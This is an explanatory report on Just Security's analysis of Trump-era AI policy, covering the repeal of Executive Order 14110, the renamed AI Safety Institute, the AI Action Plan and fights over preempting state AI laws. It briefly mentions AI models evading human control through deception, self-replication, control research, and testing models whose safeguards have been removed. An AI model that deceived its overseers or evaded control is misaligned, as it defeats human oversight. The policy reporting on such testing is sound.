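# Just Security on the Trump administration's AI policy, 2025–2026

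## The journal and the repeal of Biden's AI order

Just Security is an online journal of law and national security at New York University School of Law. Since late 2024, its contributors have followed the second Trump administration's policy on artificial intelligence: the repeal of President Biden's main AI order in January 2025, a plan for American AI dominance that summer, a long effort to override state AI laws and, in June 2026, a partial return to federal review of new models. Much of the argument concerns the safety framing of AI policy, the view that possible harm from AI systems is a reason for federal testing, reporting or limits.

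Ryan Goodman, an NYU law professor, co-founded Just Security in 2013, and the law school's Reiss Center on Law and Security houses it. The center's page, *Just Security*, describes the site as editorially independent. Former officials, academics and civil society lawyers write for it and express their own views. Contributors from different political sides include Joshua Geltzer, who often writes about AI and was a deputy White House counsel under Biden, and Dean Ball, who co-wrote a November 2024 article on open-source AI and later advised the Trump administration.

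Two weeks before the inauguration, Bridgeman and Goodman (2025), in *Announcing Just Security's Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative*, announced a program on what new technology means for security, democracy, foreign policy and rights. They named Brianna Rosen, a researcher on AI and national security, as its first director and promised a speaker series with Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Rosen had already started a series of articles called "Tech Policy under Trump 2.0", which has since grown to 18 pieces on subjects from chip exports to border technology.

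### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks in the first year alone, on subjects ranging from tenant screening to visas. In section 4.2, the part that matters most for the later argument, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require the companies building the largest models to report to the government.

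The duty covered "dual-use foundation models". These overlap heavily with what people now call frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but the order's definition depended on danger as well as ability. A model counted if it had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked across a wide range of contexts, and performed well (or could easily be modified to perform well) at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria counted even if it had safeguards.

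This test is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet. The order also set cruder reporting thresholds, which applied until Commerce wrote better ones. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and very fast internal networking. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

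Companies above the line had to disclose:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected those runs from attack;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and how they secured them;
- the results of red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harm or fail, and what they had done about those results.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any red-team results they had on biological weapons, finding software vulnerabilities and building exploits for them, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a training run or hold back a release.

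Commerce moved fairly quickly. On January 26, 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed replacing the one-time survey with mandatory quarterly reports. Companies would notify the bureau of any qualifying work under way or planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its detailed questions. Separately, the AI Safety Institute, a new body inside Commerce, began testing models before release under voluntary agreements with two developers.

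### The orders of January 20 and January 23, 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists it 59th among 78 Biden-era actions. His stated reasons, at the top of the order, concern diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation, and do not mention AI. He also told two White House policy directors to review agency actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

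Three days later Trump issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which deals only with AI and is barely two pages long. He made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, with instructions to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

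The January 20 order revoked Executive Order 14110, as Trump confirmed in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House. Justin Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, attributes the repeal to the January 23 order. The two are easy to confuse because the January 23 order opens with the statement that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but its working section already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

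Just Security seems not to have published an article about the repeal itself when it happened. Its AI archive lists no article with the repeal in the title, and neither does its digest for January 18–24, 2025. That week, contributors wrote quick explainers on the January 6 pardons, the border emergency and the withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. Their articles on technology covered the Stargate data-center project, Biden's rule on AI chip exports, his cybersecurity order, and AI transparency at the Department of Homeland Security. Some articles may still have mentioned the repeal in passing. Perhaps it didn't seem like news because Trump had promised it during the campaign.

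### Early judgments on the new direction

Five weeks before the inauguration, Rosen (2024), in *The AI Presidency*, expected change to be "more evolutionary than revolutionary", mainly because hundreds of departments and agencies had built up AI procedures and guidance that no president could quickly dismantle. She also pointed out that Trump had signed orders in 2019 and 2020 calling for safe and trustworthy AI, and that Biden's team had built on them. She did expect the new administration to drop "burdensome reporting requirements", leave companies more room to regulate themselves, and worry more about how particular sectors used AI than about how developers built it.

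The forecast about reporting came true almost at once, but the broader one was only partly right. Some Biden policy survived the first week. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, noted that Biden's January 2025 orders on AI infrastructure and cybersecurity were still in force. But the habits Rosen described mostly concerned agencies' own use of AI. No such habits had formed around the reporting duty on private developers, which consisted of one survey and one proposed rule, both less than a year old when Trump took office.

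Rosen worried more about allies. If Washington dropped joint work on AI rules, she argued, Europe would have to lead with far less investment ($9.5 billion in AI in the European Union and Britain the year before, against roughly $66 billion in the United States), and China would gain influence in the countries left out. She warned that "America First" could become "America Alone". She named the February 2025 AI summit in Paris as a test of whether Trump would cooperate with China even to a limited degree. Trump failed that test. Paras Shah, host of the Just Security podcast, reported that the United States had refused to join a summit declaration supported by 60 other nations, including China. Britain also refused to join.

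By March 2025 the debate had turned to what the action plan should contain. In *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, Janet Egan and Cole Salvador (2025) argue for safety work on grounds that a government set on dominance might accept. They compare AI to nuclear power. In the early 1970s more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power; by 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, nearly two-thirds opposed it. Egan and Salvador cite a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and add that countries were over 90 percent less likely to build plants after Chernobyl. They expect a similar backlash if AI causes a disaster, for example through a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen. The public, already more worried than excited about AI, would demand sweeping rules, American development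 would stall, and China could pull ahead.

Their requests are modest. They want the government to keep the AI Safety Institute's experts, at a time when the administration was reportedly planning to fire 500 people at NIST, the institute's parent agency. They also want continued testing of advanced models with the companies' cooperation, a central system for reporting AI incidents, and an agreed plan for who does what in a crisis. They warn repeatedly against "heavy-handed" regulation and do not ask the government to bring back the training reports required under Biden's order.

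The argument is shrewd for its audience, but it relies heavily on the analogy. A frightened public can stop a reactor, because each one needs a site and official approval. It is much less clear that the public could stop software that people already use every day, and Egan and Salvador do not discuss the difference. The remedy also does not entirely fit the danger. An incident database records failures after they happen, which is useful if small failures come before large ones, but only the testing would help if the first serious incident were the disaster.

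Others shared their support for the institute. In *Shaping the AI Action Plan*, Clara Apt and Rosen (2025) surveyed the ideas that companies and research groups sent the White House at its request. Anthropic wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute and give it statutory authority to test models for national security risks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank hostile to what it called a "risk-only" mindset in government, still wanted to preserve the institute with a new focus. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as a single point of contact for companies that chose to work with the government. Three of the think tanks asked for a national database of AI incidents. The sharpest disagreement on safety was over what should be mandatory. Google opposed mandatory disclosures that might expose trade secrets or help attackers, and the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, wanted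 any reporting rules kept narrow.

The government published 10,068 responses, but Apt and Rosen covered only about a dozen organizations, nearly all of them large companies, trade groups or established Washington institutions. Their survey therefore captures organized opinion in the capital fairly well but reflects little of what the public told the White House. Still, in March 2025, two months after the repeal, even several critics of regulation wanted some federal office to keep testing frontier models.

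### Hendrix's judgment on the repeal

Hendrix returned to the repeal on June 13, 2026. By then, Anthropic's Mythos models had alarmed officials with their ability to find and exploit software flaws, and Commerce had abruptly restricted access to the models. He argued that the administration had discarded tools "designed to surface the types of risks" it was now reacting to, such as Commerce's collection of red-team results.

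He is right about the subject matter. Discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits was one of the few topics on which companies had to give Commerce their results from the start, before NIST had written any guidance. By October 2024, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), developers had told Commerce about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. Outsiders can't judge how good that information was, because the law that Commerce used keeps such answers confidential.

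In 2026, the proposed quarterly rule would have given Commerce some extra warning about Mythos, assuming the model passed the computing threshold, which is very likely for a leading model of that year. Commerce could have known of the training run months ahead and then asked what the tests had found. But it would have seen only Anthropic's own tests, and the company made its concerns public anyway, announcing in April 2026 that it was limiting the model's release because of these abilities. The scheme looks more valuable for a developer that finds something similar and keeps quiet about it.

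A different objection is that the repeal hardly mattered. In *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, published the day after the second order, analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations argued that revoking Biden's order "had little substantive impact" by itself because agencies had essentially finished the tasks he set them. This seems correct for the many one-time reports and guidelines. It does not apply to section 4.2, the part Hendrix has in mind, which required information "on an ongoing basis".

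The scheme also had a statutory basis in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security had to connect its questions to that purpose. It argued that arms makers would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure, and that the government also had to prepare for adversaries who might misuse them. A company could have argued in court that this stretched a law about industrial capacity, but the law's wording is broad, and the 2024 survey had already gone out under it.

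No statute made the reports mandatory. The Defense Production Act allowed Commerce to request them but did not oblige it to, so the scheme depended on a president who wanted them. Commerce's authority under the Act also counts against Hendrix's word "discarded". Trump revoked the instruction to collect red-team results, but his January 20 order expressly preserved agencies' legal authority, and its list of revoked orders does not include the older one that delegated this power to Commerce. His officials could have sent developers another survey the next day. Trump returned to model testing in an order of June 2, 2026, which relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, as Michigan Public reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

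## The AI Action Plan and the renamed AI Safety Institute

Even some critics of regulation had asked the White House to keep the AI Safety Institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would stay inside NIST but be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

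The complaint is strange because the institute had no power to limit anyone. It tested models only when developers agreed, and its guidance was voluntary. Paulo Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, called the language "somewhat contradictory" the next day, because Lutnick promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to stop those standards from limiting innovators.

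### The center's new tasks

Lutnick gave the center six tasks, which include much of the institute's old work. The center would still write voluntary guidance on the security of AI systems, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and test their models for abilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also develop tests with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

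The additions mostly concern foreign competition. Lutnick told the center to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track who was adopting foreign systems, and search adversaries' systems for backdoors and covert influence. He also told it to defend American companies abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and to secure American dominance of international AI standards. The center would also be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, which is very close to what OpenAI had suggested in March.

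The list omits some of the institute's earlier aims. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, spoke in March 2024 about watermarking, which helps people tell synthetic content from real content, and about reducing the risks of models. Her staff had also talked with allied governments about common conditions for companies that operate globally. Lutnick did not mention watermarking, and he described foreign rules mainly as something to resist.

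The word "demonstrable" may also narrow the work. Testers can already measure whether a model helps a novice make a chemical weapon. It is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a model will evade human control, a danger that Biden's order listed and Lutnick's statement leaves out. But his three examples follow the words "such as", so he did not forbid the center to study that danger.

### The Action Plan

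Seven weeks later, on July 23, 2025, the White House published the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in January. Loeb & Loeb's *What To Know About "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, American AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The first is largely about removing rules and encouraging people to use AI, the second about data centers and the power to run them, and the third about selling American AI to allies while keeping advanced chips from adversaries. Most of the plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies. Trump signed three executive orders on AI the same day.

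In the plan's introduction, which researchers at the Center for a New American Security annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025), the White House argued that whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain economically and militarily. This helps explain why Lutnick had put "standards" in the AI Safety Institute's new name and made dominance over AI standards one of its tasks.

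### Winter-Levy's assessment

Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published Just Security's most detailed response two days after the plan came out. In *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), he finds more continuity with Biden than the White House's rhetoric suggested. Both administrations wanted to help American AI companies grow, expand government use of AI, and speed up permits for the data centers and power that advanced models need. Rosen's forecast of evolution rather than revolution was fairly accurate on these subjects.

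He also sees breaks. The White House generally put innovation ahead of guardrails. It wanted agencies to buy models only from developers who keep them free of "ideological bias", but did not explain how to check for it. It also proposed withholding AI funding from states with "burdensome" AI rules.

Winter-Levy notes that the White House avoided the word "safety" but still recommended a good deal of safety work. CAISI would run an "evaluations ecosystem" and test models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a longer list of risks than Lutnick's. The government would support research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on control (keeping a model within limits even if it behaves badly). It would invest in biosecurity to stop people from synthesizing dangerous pathogens. A new information-sharing center would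 let AI companies and the government report incidents to each other quickly.

This covers much of what Egan and Salvador had requested in March, and it won over some people who worry about advanced AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, put the section on testing frontier models first among his favorites. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the White House's acknowledgment that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks. He added that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

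Winter-Levy made the same point and wrote that CAISI in particular would need "adequate resources and congressional codification", meaning a law that establishes the center. He doubted that the government would attract the necessary staff. The administration had done little to repair federal hiring, and the Department of Government Efficiency, its cost-cutting team, had often dismissed probationary employees, who tend to be younger and better with technology. He also found the plan's urgency about AI research hard to reconcile with the administration's hostility toward universities and science funding. Two weeks later, a Bloomberg Law commentary, *White House's AI Action Plan Fails to Say Who Will Do the Work* (2025), made a similar complaint in its headline.

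Winter-Levy's sharpest criticism concerns export controls. The White House called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security, yet a week earlier the administration had approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a powerful chip for running AI models. Lutnick defended such sales as a way to keep adversaries "addicted to the American technology stack". Winter-Levy accepts that the trade-off is difficult but finds little guidance in the plan on how to make it. He suspects that the administration was avoiding steps that might anger Beijing during trade talks. The day after the plan came out, the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced processors into China in three months.

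The plan does not mention immigration. Winter-Levy points out that about half of the PhD-level AI researchers in the United States were born abroad and that immigrants founded almost two-thirds of the top AI startups. These figures do not measure how many future immigrants the administration's policies would keep away. He finds the omission politically understandable because skilled immigration divides Trump's supporters in the technology industry from the rest of his base.

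Winter-Levy expects similar trouble over jobs. The White House offered only "perfunctory" support for retraining workers, and he wonders whether the alliance between technology executives and economic populists would survive if AI began to replace people. The administration also wanted allies to build on American technology while it imposed tariffs on them. Some foreign governments already worried about depending too much on American cloud companies, and he thinks coercive trade policy makes American technology harder to sell.

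### Other Just Security work on the plan

Joshua Geltzer (2025) published a preview, *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan Is Coming*, a week before Winter-Levy's article, when the plan was not yet out. He offered questions for judging the plan and took the volume of public comments as a sign of how much people cared about the administration's approach. Geltzer and Winter-Levy then joined Rosen and Jenny Marron on a Just Security podcast, *Decoding Trump's AI Playbook*, released the day after the plan. The episode's summary includes questions close to Winter-Levy's, such as whether the country was building the right guardrails and what message the plan sent to allies.

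China published its own plan for global AI governance three days after the American one. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* compares the two. Both governments wanted much more computing infrastructure. Beijing wrote about cooperation, help for the Global South and a widely recognized framework for AI safety without mentioning the United States, while Washington openly described China as an adversary. On energy, the White House cited China's larger power supply as a reason to build faster and dismissed environmental concerns. Beijing promised "sustainable" AI, which critics consider incompatible with the speed and scale both countries want.

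The comparison also complicates Lutnick's defense of the H20 sales. Beijing claimed that the chips might allow tracking or remote shutdown, and discouraged Chinese companies from using them. Selling chips to a rival creates dependence only if the rival's government lets its companies rely on them. But American control over hardware still mattered. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, delayed a model after struggling to replace Nvidia chips with Huawei's.

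*Dueling Strategies* is less convincing on regulation. It dismisses as "unfounded" the claim that rules hinder innovation and cites Uber as a company that succeeded by adapting to them. One company is weak evidence, and Uber is an odd choice because it was known for starting service in cities before it had permission. The article concludes that neither government offered a credible way to bridge their differences, which leaves nobody in charge of AI governance worldwide.

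### Did the substance change, or only the word?

Just Security's contributors wrote very little about the renaming. Winter-Levy mentions it in a parenthesis, "formerly the AI Safety Institute". *Dueling Strategies* illustrates governments' turn away from safety with Britain, which had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that year. It does not mention the American change, made seven weeks before the plan.

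Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement MacKenzie quotes in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He pointed to the center's work on security flaws, model testing and risks from both American and foreign models, and said lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority. Carson had reason to sound pleased, since his group wanted the office to survive and had little to gain from criticizing the officials who had kept it. But his reading fits Lutnick's list of tasks quite well.

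The case for a real loss rests partly on changes to the center and partly on changes to the wider policy. The center's stated aims no longer include watermarking, and they now include defending American companies against foreign rules. *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* (2025), by J.B. Branch, Ilana Beller and Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen, describes a "decisive federal pivot away from oversight and toward aggressive deregulation". If they are right, the center could run the same tests as before and still matter less, because fewer officials elsewhere would be ready to act on a bad result.

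The center's new name replaced "safety" with "standards." In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, published by Just Security on June 30, 2026, law professor Ignacio Cofone argues that public bodies have mostly failed to write the technical standards that AI laws rely on, so companies end up defining compliance for themselves. European standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline under the European Union's AI Act. In the United States, employers test AI hiring tools against guidelines that federal agencies wrote in 1978 for paper-and-pencil exams. Cofone attributes much of the failure to the distance between engineers, who think about how systems fail, and lawyers, who think about who is responsible. He notes that even Executive Order 14110, which described tests for dangerous abilities in detail, did not settle how the results would affect liability.

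Cofone does not mention CAISI, although one of the center's tasks is to help industry develop voluntary standards. He considers a standard good if a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. CAISI could provide part of such a standard by designing its own tests, but it cannot require anyone to pass them. Its stated focus on security also leaves out most of Cofone's examples, such as wrongful fraud accusations and biased hiring.

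### The center in 2026

The center's agreements with developers are the best evidence for Carson's view. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs with the old institute in August 2024, and the center later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, the center added Google, Microsoft, and xAI, so the number of companies working with the office more than doubled after the administration dropped "safety" from its name. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the new agreements let the government test models before and after release, and that developers may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can use these versions to measure what a model can do if someone gets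 past its refusals.

Its leadership was much less steady. The White House pushed out the director, Collin Burns, four days after he started in April 2026 because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) relays a report that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director while keeping his old job. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it did not name the center among the agencies involved, even though Lutnick had listed cybersecurity first among the risks he told the center to study.

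Congress moved slowly toward meeting Winter-Levy's conditions. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the center into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, compared with the $10 million or less that Congress had provided for 2026. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million and removing the bill's cap on technical experts, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The bill still needed a vote of the full House.

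A statute could fix the office's name and tasks as well as provide money. Lutnick was able to change both with a press release because no law set either one. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November, officials at the center had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to Trump could bring the center prominence and funding. It also puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

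By then the center had changed its name again. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Some agencies still use the old term, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). By late October the office was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, almost word for word, with "AI" changed to "SI", so this second renaming, at least, seems to have changed only the wording.

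Testing also continued. In October the center and Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Their partnership dates from February 2025, when the office was still the AI Safety Institute, and the government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best about two-thirds. They also answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them, which makes DualChem a small example of the outside measure Cofone wants.

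It is less clear how much the public will learn from such work. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The Associated Press wrote that the center had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. NIST lists two documents on methods under the center's newest name. One is about preparing for incidents during training and testing, and the other is a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much a model helps its user. The evaluations that NIST lists by model name cover Chinese systems from DeepSeek and Z.ai, not the unreleased American models that the five developers agreed to let the center test.

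## The attempts to override state AI laws

Congress has passed no general law on how private companies build or use AI, so most American AI rules come from the states. Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to displace those rules through preemption, the principle under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can specify which state laws it is preempting, and courts can also infer preemption when nobody could obey both sets of rules or when federal rules leave no room for state ones. A federal agency can preempt state law only with authority from Congress, and a president cannot do it just by signing an order.

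### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and localities from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their race with China. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, argues on *Notice & Comment*, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, that developers "cannot afford to conduct 50 different training runs" to suit 50 states, because training a frontier model can take months and vast amounts of computing.

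That argument is a good one against states that make conflicting demands about how a model is built, but it is weaker against most of the frontier AI laws that states have passed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. They require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which developers can do without training a second model.

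David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, attacked the moratorium in *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium*, the first of several articles he wrote for Just Security on the subject. He accepts that Congress can regulate AI companies and that its rules would displace contrary state rules. But the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. The Supreme Court has derived from it the anti-commandeering doctrine, which bars Congress from ordering state legislatures to pass laws or refrain from passing them.

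He relies mainly on *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports gambling. The law gave no one a federal right to run a betting business and placed no federal restrictions on those who did, so the Court could read it only as a direct command to the states. Rubenstein sees the same flaw in the moratorium, which regulated no private conduct and was not part of a wider federal scheme for AI.

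The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is the difficult comparison because it also looks like an order to the states. It bars them from making laws "relating to rates, routes, or services" of airlines. In *Murphy*, however, the Court treated the act as valid because it gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes. Rubenstein adds that Congress passed it as part of a comprehensive system of airline regulation.

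A defender of the moratorium could argue that it implicitly gave AI developers a similar right. Congress has also barred states from taxing internet access since 1998, under a law that leaves the matter largely unregulated. Rubenstein replies that if a ban on state action can create a private right merely as a by-product, there is no longer any difference between preemption and commandeering. He seems right about the text the House passed. But he also accepts that Congress could regulate private actors by explicitly granting them a right, so a better-drafted moratorium might well survive. He thinks the doctrine would still be useful because it forces Congress to debate the right it is granting.

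His policy argument, which doesn't depend on the drafting, is that nobody has a tested blueprint for regulating a general-purpose technology, and states can try different rules without committing the whole country. Even a failed bill can be informative. California's SB 1047, which would have made frontier developers reduce the risk of catastrophic harm, drew opposition from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, all of which had spoken in favor of government oversight in Washington.

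In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the ban to federal broadband money. A state could have kept its AI laws by giving up the money, so *Murphy* would have mattered much less. As Rubenstein acknowledges, Congress may attach conditions to its grants provided it does not coerce the states. The dispute would have been about how much money was at stake and how it was connected to AI. No court considered these questions, because the Senate voted 99–1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the provision.

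### The Action Plan's funding threat

Three weeks later the White House tried a similar approach without Congress. In the AI Action Plan, it told the Office of Management and Budget to steer AI-related funding away from states with "burdensome" AI rules. It also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to find state AI rules that interfered with the commission's work under the Communications Act.

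In *The AI Action Plan and Federalism*, Rubenstein argues that because the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, the president cannot add his own condition to money Congress has appropriated for a program, or withhold the money from states that ignore that condition. He also says the Senate's vote "leaves no doubt about Congress's intentions", which is a little too strong. Courts are usually wary of reading much into a proposal's failure, although in the 1952 case over President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, the justices gave weight to Congress's earlier refusal to grant such a power.

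Even Congress has to meet three tests when it attaches conditions to money for the states, and Rubenstein thinks the plan could fail them all:

- The condition must be clear. The White House did not define "burdensome", and "AI-related" funding could mean anything from research grants to police technology.
- It must relate to the purpose of the money. A state that regulates AI in hiring might lose a transportation grant meant to improve traffic flow.
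- It must not be coercive. This would depend on the sums involved and on whether the government cut programs that states already relied on.

His argument about clarity is strong. On the other two tests, his case depends on how officials would have carried out the plan, as he partly concedes. The plan covered discretionary funding, which agencies have some choice in awarding, and directed them to limit it if a state's rules might make the money less effective. That connects the condition to the grant, at least loosely. A state would have a strong case if it lost highway money over a hiring law, but not if it lost a grant for testing AI systems that its own law forbade.

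The instruction to the FCC looks weaker. According to Rubenstein, the Communications Act gives the commission no general power over AI, so it would have to rely on vague language. Courts once deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). The commission might also face the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of "vast economic and political significance". Rubenstein says AI preemption "could easily qualify", though much would depend on how far the commission went.

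### The December 2025 order and the task force

By November 19, 2025, Republicans in Congress were again circulating language to preempt state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The next day, they launched a last-minute attempt to put it into the annual defense bill, but the attempt also failed. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

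Trump gave several agencies tasks to complete by March 11, 2026. He told Commerce to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and a notice making states with such laws ineligible for certain broadband funding. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. The FCC was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models once Commerce had finished its list. The Justice Department was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states. Andy Jung (2026) of the think tank TechFreedom found in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that only the Justice Department met the deadline. In late June, Commerce and the Federal Trade Commission still had not published their documents.

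Rubenstein's next article, in March 2026, does not mention the order. But his objections to the Action Plan apply with little change to the order's broadband and FCC provisions, because Congress had still not approved the funding condition or given the FCC power over AI. They don't apply to the task force, since the Justice Department needs no new power to argue in court that a state law is unconstitutional.

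One of the task force's assigned arguments is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts have long held that states may not unduly burden such commerce even where Congress has passed no law. The obvious obstacle is a 2023 Supreme Court decision that let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised most of them. Frazier thinks frontier models are different because pork producers can afford new pens, while training a separate model for California would be "a billion dollar undertaking".

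This distinction might persuade a court if a state told developers how to train their models, but it would help much less against a law that requires a report. The wider doctrine on state laws with effects outside the state is also unsettled, and Frazier's own House testimony cites scholars who doubt it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Frazier and Langrée give local examples of matters that belong to the states, such as zoning, professional licensing and law enforcement.

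The task force's first success came in Colorado, whose AI Act was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it. Lawmakers then replaced the act with a narrower one. Jung counts this as a win for the task force, and it was a political one. But the state gave way so quickly that the case shows little about how the government's arguments would fare against a state that defended its law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal that singled out the original act in July, after its repeal.

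In August the department again supported a lawsuit led by xAI, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which creates fake nude images of people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in someone else's case (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). Jung had warned in June that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, and that the department would find it harder to sue without a private company in the lead.

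The department has since created another AI task force, which is easy to confuse with this one. Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the new group coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

### The White House framework of March 2026

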